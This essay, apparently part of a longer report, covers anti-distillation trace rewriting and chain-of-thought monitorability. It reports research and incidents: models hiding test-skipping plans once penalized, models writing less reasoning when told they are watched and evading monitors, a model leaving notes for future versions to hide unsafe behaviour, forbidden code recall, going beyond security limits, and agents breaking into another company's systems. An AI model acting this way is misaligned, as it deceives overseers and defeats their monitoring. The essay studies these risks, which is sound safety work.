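One Gemini user in *Massive Regression* asked Google how it could give developers detailed information without also giving it to competitors. Another suggested showing raw thoughts in AI Studio and the Gemini app, where people type their own questions, and keeping summaries in the API, where distillers can automate requests. The same user later suggested that Google ask for identification first. That would make fake accounts harder to open, but some distillers buy access through resellers or relay requests from real customers.

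Ding and colleagues rewrite the trace itself, in two steps that rely on the different ways people and student models use it.

The rewriting first removes the model's remarks to itself, such as "Hmm" and "Wait". Although these words contain little information, they account for an outsized share of the changes that fine-tuning makes to a student model. This is because fine-tuning adjusts a student most on words it didn't expect, and Ding and colleagues found that students give "Wait" and similar words low probabilities throughout training.

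The second step puts each intermediate result before the working that leads to it. In the counting problem, the rewritten trace might read, "There are 47 numbers divisible by 3 or 5, because 33 + 20 = 53 and six of them appear twice. There are 41 divisible by only one of the two, because those six have to go as well." People often read proofs in this order, but a student model trained on it learns to write 47 before doing the sum, and models often get a result wrong when they have to state it before working it out. Lee and colleagues had found the same weakness by accident, when students trained on traces written toward a known answer began giving answers early and scored 16 points lower.

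A small model with 1.5 billion parameters does the rewriting and adds about 4% to the computing needed for a large reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1. The rewritten traces keep most of the original wording. Ding and colleagues found a close match in the new version for 91% of the pieces of the original, compared with 18% in a summary.

Rewriting the traces modestly reduces what student models learn from them. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 54.17% on the 2024 AIME after training on the original traces and 46.88% after training on the rewritten ones, a difference of about two of the contest's 30 problems. The student still learned from the rewritten text, and a distiller might well accept the lower score.

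Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, call the effect of Ding and colleagues' method limited and report a much larger effect from their own. They have an assistant model rewrite each trace to make it worse training material while keeping the answer correct and the text coherent. Another model proposes instructions for the assistant, and the researchers score each one by how much it lowers the accuracy of some test students. The best instructions cut student accuracy by up to 61.3%, and the teacher's own accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more, possibly because they were better at learning the corrupted reasoning.

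That figure is the largest drop they found, and the explanation for it should worry developers. The traces read smoothly and end in the right answer, but a capable student can pick up bad reasoning from them only if they contain it. Ma and colleagues require a rewritten trace to preserve the meaning of the original, but a developer looking for the step where a model went wrong needs to see the model's own steps. With a subtly spoiled trace, the developer could end up looking for a mistake the model never made.

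The same technique can mark traces instead of spoiling them. The assistant model works an arbitrary association into the text, and a student model that trains on it picks up the association. According to Ma and colleagues, the provider can then identify the student by asking it a few questions, with almost no false alarms. Marking doesn't prevent copying, and a provider may have little recourse against a foreign company even with proof. But marked traces remain good enough to train on, so they should also be useful for debugging.

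Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that distillers who notice a defense will work around it, and that several earlier defenses are easy to notice. For example, one answer to a school word problem under antidistillation sampling contained the words "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber", which are no use to an honest reader either.

Their own method, TraceGuard, changes as little of the text as possible. They prove that if a provider adds random noise of strength σ² to k tokens, a standard measure of how far the text departs from the teacher's normal output is at most kσ²/2, so halving the number of changed tokens halves the limit. TraceGuard deletes a few sentences that strongly influence the rest of the trace, mostly those that express a plan for the next step or doubt about the last one. It finds them by their typical words. Student models learn less from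 the edited trace, and the text stays coherent.

Developers need those sentences too. In the counting problem, the model catches its mistake when it writes, "Wait, taking away 6 once removes the double count." Without that sentence, the trace would jump from 47 to 41 without explanation. This is less of a problem with Ding and colleagues' method, which removes the word "Wait" but keeps the reason for the change.

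The evidence on distillers who adapt is discouraging for all of these methods. Libon and colleagues got around antidistillation sampling by deleting repeated passages and asking again when an answer was wrong. Both tricks would work less well on rewritten traces, which don't repeat themselves and end in correct answers. But Javaheri and colleagues found that later reinforcement learning can undo a defense that looked effective right after fine-tuning, and practice on new problems seems likely to correct a student model's habit of stating results too early. Ding and colleagues' comparison didn't test this, because its students had only ordinary fine-tuning.

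A distiller could also rewrite the traces again. Zhang and colleagues' inversion model had to fill in most of the steps from a short summary, and its students still learned from the result. A trace rewritten by Ding and colleagues would still contain nearly all the steps, so an open model would only have to put them back in order. If that worked, Ding and colleagues' rewriting would do little more than add to the distiller's processing. A provider that accepted this would give up some protection and use about 4% more computing in return for traces that developers could use.

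## What safety research gains and loses

Only one of the arguments for hiding reasoning is that it benefits research into the models themselves. OpenAI made this argument in 2024, claiming that hiding the traces lets it avoid training the traces themselves, which keeps them useful for monitoring. If OpenAI is right, hiding the traces protects a way of catching dangerous models. Hiding them also prevents most outside researchers who would like to check those models from seeing the traces.

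### Does hiding keep the trace honest?

The argument assumes that users will complain about the reasoning they read, that the company will respond by training the model to write nicer reasoning, and that the model will then learn to leave its real plans out of the trace.

In an experiment published in March 2025, OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and rewarded it when its code passed the tests. Sometimes the model cheated, for example by making the program skip a test instead of fixing the fault, and it often wrote in its trace that it meant to. A second model, acting as a monitor, read the traces and flagged these plans. When OpenAI began to penalize flagged traces, the model still cheated in many cases but mostly stopped writing about it, so the monitor missed it.

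In most of one trace, the penalized model carefully diagnoses a faulty counter. Near the end it lists a repair, "or test adapted to behavior", which apparently means changing the test to fit the faulty code. A monitor could easily overlook those words. Some readers doubted that the model was disguising anything, since it may not need to reason to skip a test and the rest of the trace could be filler, but the monitor would miss the cheating either way.

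The experiment is good evidence that a company shouldn't penalize what its model writes in the trace. But the penalties came from OpenAI's own monitor, not from customers. Hiding the trace from the public removes one source of pressure but leaves the company's own, which may be stronger, because a company that catches its model planning to cheat will want to punish it. OpenAI's real protection is its rule against training the trace, and it could keep that rule while letting customers read the trace.

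There is less evidence that readers would complain enough for a company to change its training. Developers who used Gemini complained when Google removed its raw thoughts, and some had liked how candid the thoughts were. But developers are probably more tolerant of odd text than the general public, and a company with hundreds of millions of chat users has more reason to worry about screenshots of it.

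Displaying traces could also put pressure on AI companies to keep them accurate. A developer who debugs with traces wants to know what the model really did, and may move to a competitor whose traces are more useful.

A study that OpenAI published in March 2026 with researchers from several universities allows a rough comparison of models with visible and hidden traces. The researchers gave 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks, each with an extra instruction about the trace, such as avoiding a certain word, and measured how often the models obeyed. A low score is good for monitoring, because a model that can change its trace on request might also be able to hide a plan. The scores ranged from 0.1% to about 15.4%, and DeepSeek-R1, whose traces anyone can read, had the lowest, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*.

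R1's reasoning was displayed in full, and the model still couldn't make it look better than it was, so hiding doesn't seem necessary for monitoring. But this is only one model, and the score measures what a model can do with its trace, not whether the trace is honest. Hiding also removes a check on the company. Outsiders who read the traces of each new version could notice if they suddenly became polished, while customers who can't see the traces have to trust that the company has left them alone.

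OpenAI's rule against training the trace may also be stricter than it needs to be. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a model for traces that are informative about its own output. Their measure is mutual information, which is the average, over many questions, of

log [p(output | trace) / p(output)]

Suppose the model in the counting problem would answer 41 with probability 0.02 if it wrote nothing, and 0.9 after writing its trace. That case contributes log(45), or about 3.8. A trace that doesn't affect the answer contributes nothing. Training doesn't reward the model for fooling a monitor, because no monitor is involved.

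Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor for different reasons: compression of the trace, training against a monitor, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. But a trace can predict an answer well and still omit the motive for it, so the method doesn't guarantee that a model will write down a plan to deceive.

### Why the strongest models are becoming harder to monitor

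In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI systems that reason in human language offer a unique opportunity for safety, but warned that this opportunity might be fragile. Their co-authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper acknowledges that reading reasoning traces, like every other known method of oversight, misses some misbehavior. It recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

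OpenAI has hidden its models' traces from the start, but the traces have still become harder to monitor. On the benchmark from the March 2026 study, with traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its trace in 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, followed them in 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring its reasoning. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning before its tool calls.

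On November 10, OpenAI published an explanation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which tracks two measures. The first is a model's control over its trace, as in the March benchmark, and the second is how much the model can do without a trace. If a model can solve the counting problem in a single step, it doesn't need to write down the subtractions, so a monitor has nothing to read.

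The second measure improves with better pretraining. Perplexity describes how well a pretrained model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = e^loss

The loss is the same average as in supervised fine-tuning. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.8 gives a perplexity of about 6.0. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity before fine-tuning could reason better without a reasoning trace. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks all the leading companies to publish the correlation for their own models, as OpenAI has done. Every developer tries to lower perplexity, so nearly all are probably making their models harder to monitor as a side effect.

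A model's architecture can also make its reasoning harder to monitor. Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, in which the model goes over the same input several times before it writes anything, so more of the computation leaves no text behind. Pachocki wrote on X in September that he expected monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes" (Fortune, 2026). The November study lists some architectural changes among the causes, but Pachocki is right that there are others, since reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its trace.

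According to Inc. Russia, a small model with a long reasoning trace can sometimes match a larger model with a short one and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. A company that serves millions of requests therefore has a financial reason to choose the model with the shorter trace.

None of these causes depends on whether the public can read the trace, so hiding it couldn't have prevented the decline. Hiding it may still prevent further decline caused by complaints, but OpenAI claimed much more than that in 2024.

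It is unclear how serious the decline is. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies, and in some trials the models with more control over their traces were no better at evading a monitor. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes evasion mostly in tests that told the model to evade, and reports no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary text. OpenAI also says Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But the direction is discouraging, because OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests (quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

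### How much a trace tells a monitor

What safety research gains or loses depends on whether reading reasoning traces catches misbehavior. OpenAI said in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

A 2026 test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the opposite result. AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the runs that contained a violation when it had only the record of actions, and 51% when it also had the full trace, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The monitor may have accepted the other model's justifications, and AISI warns that two models from the same family can have similar blind spots. OpenAI didn't say how many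 runs the comparison covered or why the trace made the monitor worse.

Reasoning traces also omit some of what influences a model's answers. In April 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When the hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

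Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since argued that this test is too strict, because a hint can influence the steps of a trace without being named in it. For some models, they judged more than half of the traces that failed the test to be faithful by other measures.

If traces often mislead monitors, as these findings suggest, OpenAI has less to protect by hiding them, and outsiders lose less when they can't read them. But learning which traces mislead requires studying many of them, along with what the models then did. OpenAI and Anthropic can do this with their own models at any time.

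### What outsiders can study

In October 2026 Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that Zhipu's open-weight model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect later versions of itself. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals. Anyone with the hardware can run GLM-5.3, look for the same reasoning, and dispute Apollo's interpretation.

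The security company Irregular studied the same model later that month. It used an AI agent to help review transcripts in which GLM-5.3 searched for flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which gave it a clue or confirmed what it had already found. When Irregular forbade the model to write out remembered code, it repeatedly did so anyway. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports Irregular's advice that operators monitor the model's reasoning as well as its actions and results.

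Panfilov and colleagues saw similar recall in Claude Opus 4.8, but only through a security flaw. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw, so nobody outside the company can check newer Claude models for this recall.

For most closed models, the public depends on what the company chooses to report. OpenAI has been fairly open about some embarrassing findings. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions during training, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behavior from the user. This resembles what Apollo saw in GLM-5.3 but is more worrying. Outsiders can't read Sol's traces to find out how often it happened, or whether OpenAI has described the worst cases.

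Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, is especially hard to study from answers alone. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of tests of its models' behavior. In a study published in November, it counted how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. The rates ranged from 57% to 83.7% on one test and from 4.6% to 23.5% in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Exame reported. An outsider who sees only a refusal can't tell whether the model refused because of the request itself or because it suspected a test.

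A trace can also help testers tell a mistake from a deliberate violation. AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within the limits of a simulated security job. Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI said Astra's reasoning often showed that it had recognized the limits and gone ahead anyway. A tester who saw only the actions might have concluded that the instructions were unclear. Unclear instructions were part of the problem, since spelling out the limits greatly reduced the behavior.

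Researchers without access to hidden traces mostly use open-weight models, as Griot, Lee, Libon and their colleagues did in their distillation studies. Results from these models carry over to closed models only in part. In the March 2026 study, both closed and open models had little control over their traces, so a researcher who had tested only Qwen and gpt-oss would have reached the right conclusion about GPT-5. The same conclusion would have been badly wrong about Astra six months later. The hint experiment led to the same general conclusion for Claude and R1, but their rates differed by 14 points.

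OpenAI's traces also tend to be more garbled than Claude's or Gemini's, so a monitor that works well on a clear open model might work less well on them. If Zhipu built GLM-5.3 partly by distilling American models, as Anthropic says, some of its reasoning habits may come from those models, and a researcher can't easily tell which habits do.

In April 2026 OpenAI released most of the datasets from its monitorability tests, with code for the main score, g-mean² (Guan, Wang et al., 2026). The score multiplies the share of bad runs that a monitor catches by the share of good runs that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. A university group can now run these tests on gpt-oss or GLM-5.3, but not on GPT-6.2, because the monitor would need the full reasoning trace, which outsiders can't see.

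### Who gets the full trace

Companies have shown hidden traces to selected outsiders without any obvious harm to their business. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, use their most capable internal models and read the raw traces, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.

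Traces were even more useful after an actual failure. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and METR and the safety group Redwood Research investigated. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, said that not having the transcripts of the agents' reasoning would have greatly hindered the work (Infobae, *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar*, 2026). These outside investigators could explain what had happened because OpenAI let them see reasoning that it hides from customers.

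Longer arrangements followed in the fall. On October 15 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, the research group Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training.

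| Reader | Full traces | What it may publish | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, in the pilot with four companies | Yes, from their most capable internal models | A public report that marks important redactions | A single month, and only the companies that took part |
| METR at Anthropic | Probably, since traces aren't on the list of exclusions | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, without a veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
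| Anthropic's evaluators with the lowest level of access, such as SecureBio | Depends on the task | Only what Anthropic approves | Narrow investigations |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Yes, where available, from agreed training runs | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Agreed claims, models and periods, and staff approved by OpenAI |
| METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Depends on each agreed scope | Public reports. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | The subject each agreed to assess |
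| AISI | Yes, for its tests of Astra | Test results | For a time, only OpenAI's models could process the traces |
| Everyone else | Only from open-weight models, unless a company agrees | Anything | No hidden traces |

Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture matters for monitoring because some architectural changes let a model do more without writing anything, as OpenAI's November study found. METR may therefore see traces becoming shorter at Anthropic without knowing why. Anthropic worries about leaks because the same evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it generally tries to share architectural details after internal approval when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The six METR employees can't share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

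The restriction on AISI shows how preventing distillation can interfere with a safety test. AISI had the full traces, but OpenAI temporarily asked it to process them only with OpenAI's models, probably because it didn't want its models' reasoning to pass through a rival's servers. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. It also left AISI dependent on monitors from the same family as the model under test, which AISI feared might share that model's blind spots. An open-weight monitor running on AISI's own computers might have protected the traces just as well.

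The agreement with Apollo also limits how much readers can verify. Apollo can't publish anything it learned in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and its choice of evaluators but argues that it falls short of the promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give evaluators an employee's level of access.

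Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

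Informal contact with outsiders is risky for employees. OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who have called for preserving trace monitoring. According to Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı*, OpenAI said they had broken company policy by sharing sensitive information with an outside AI safety organization, and denied that the dismissals were related to their safety concerns. Korbak and Balesni are listed first on the 2025 paper on monitorability. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees are now more likely to wait for a formal agreement before they discuss traces with an outsider.

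Under all of these agreements, the company chooses who reads the reasoning. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful, and a researcher with an unpopular theory about Claude's reasoning may never get to test it. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

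Regulators don't need an invitation from developers, but so far they get less than invited researchers do. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers file with the EU's AI Office the reports on monitorability that Korbak and colleagues asked for, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The AI Office can learn from such a filing that a model's traces have become less reliable, but the filing is the company's own account, and an official would need the traces to check it.
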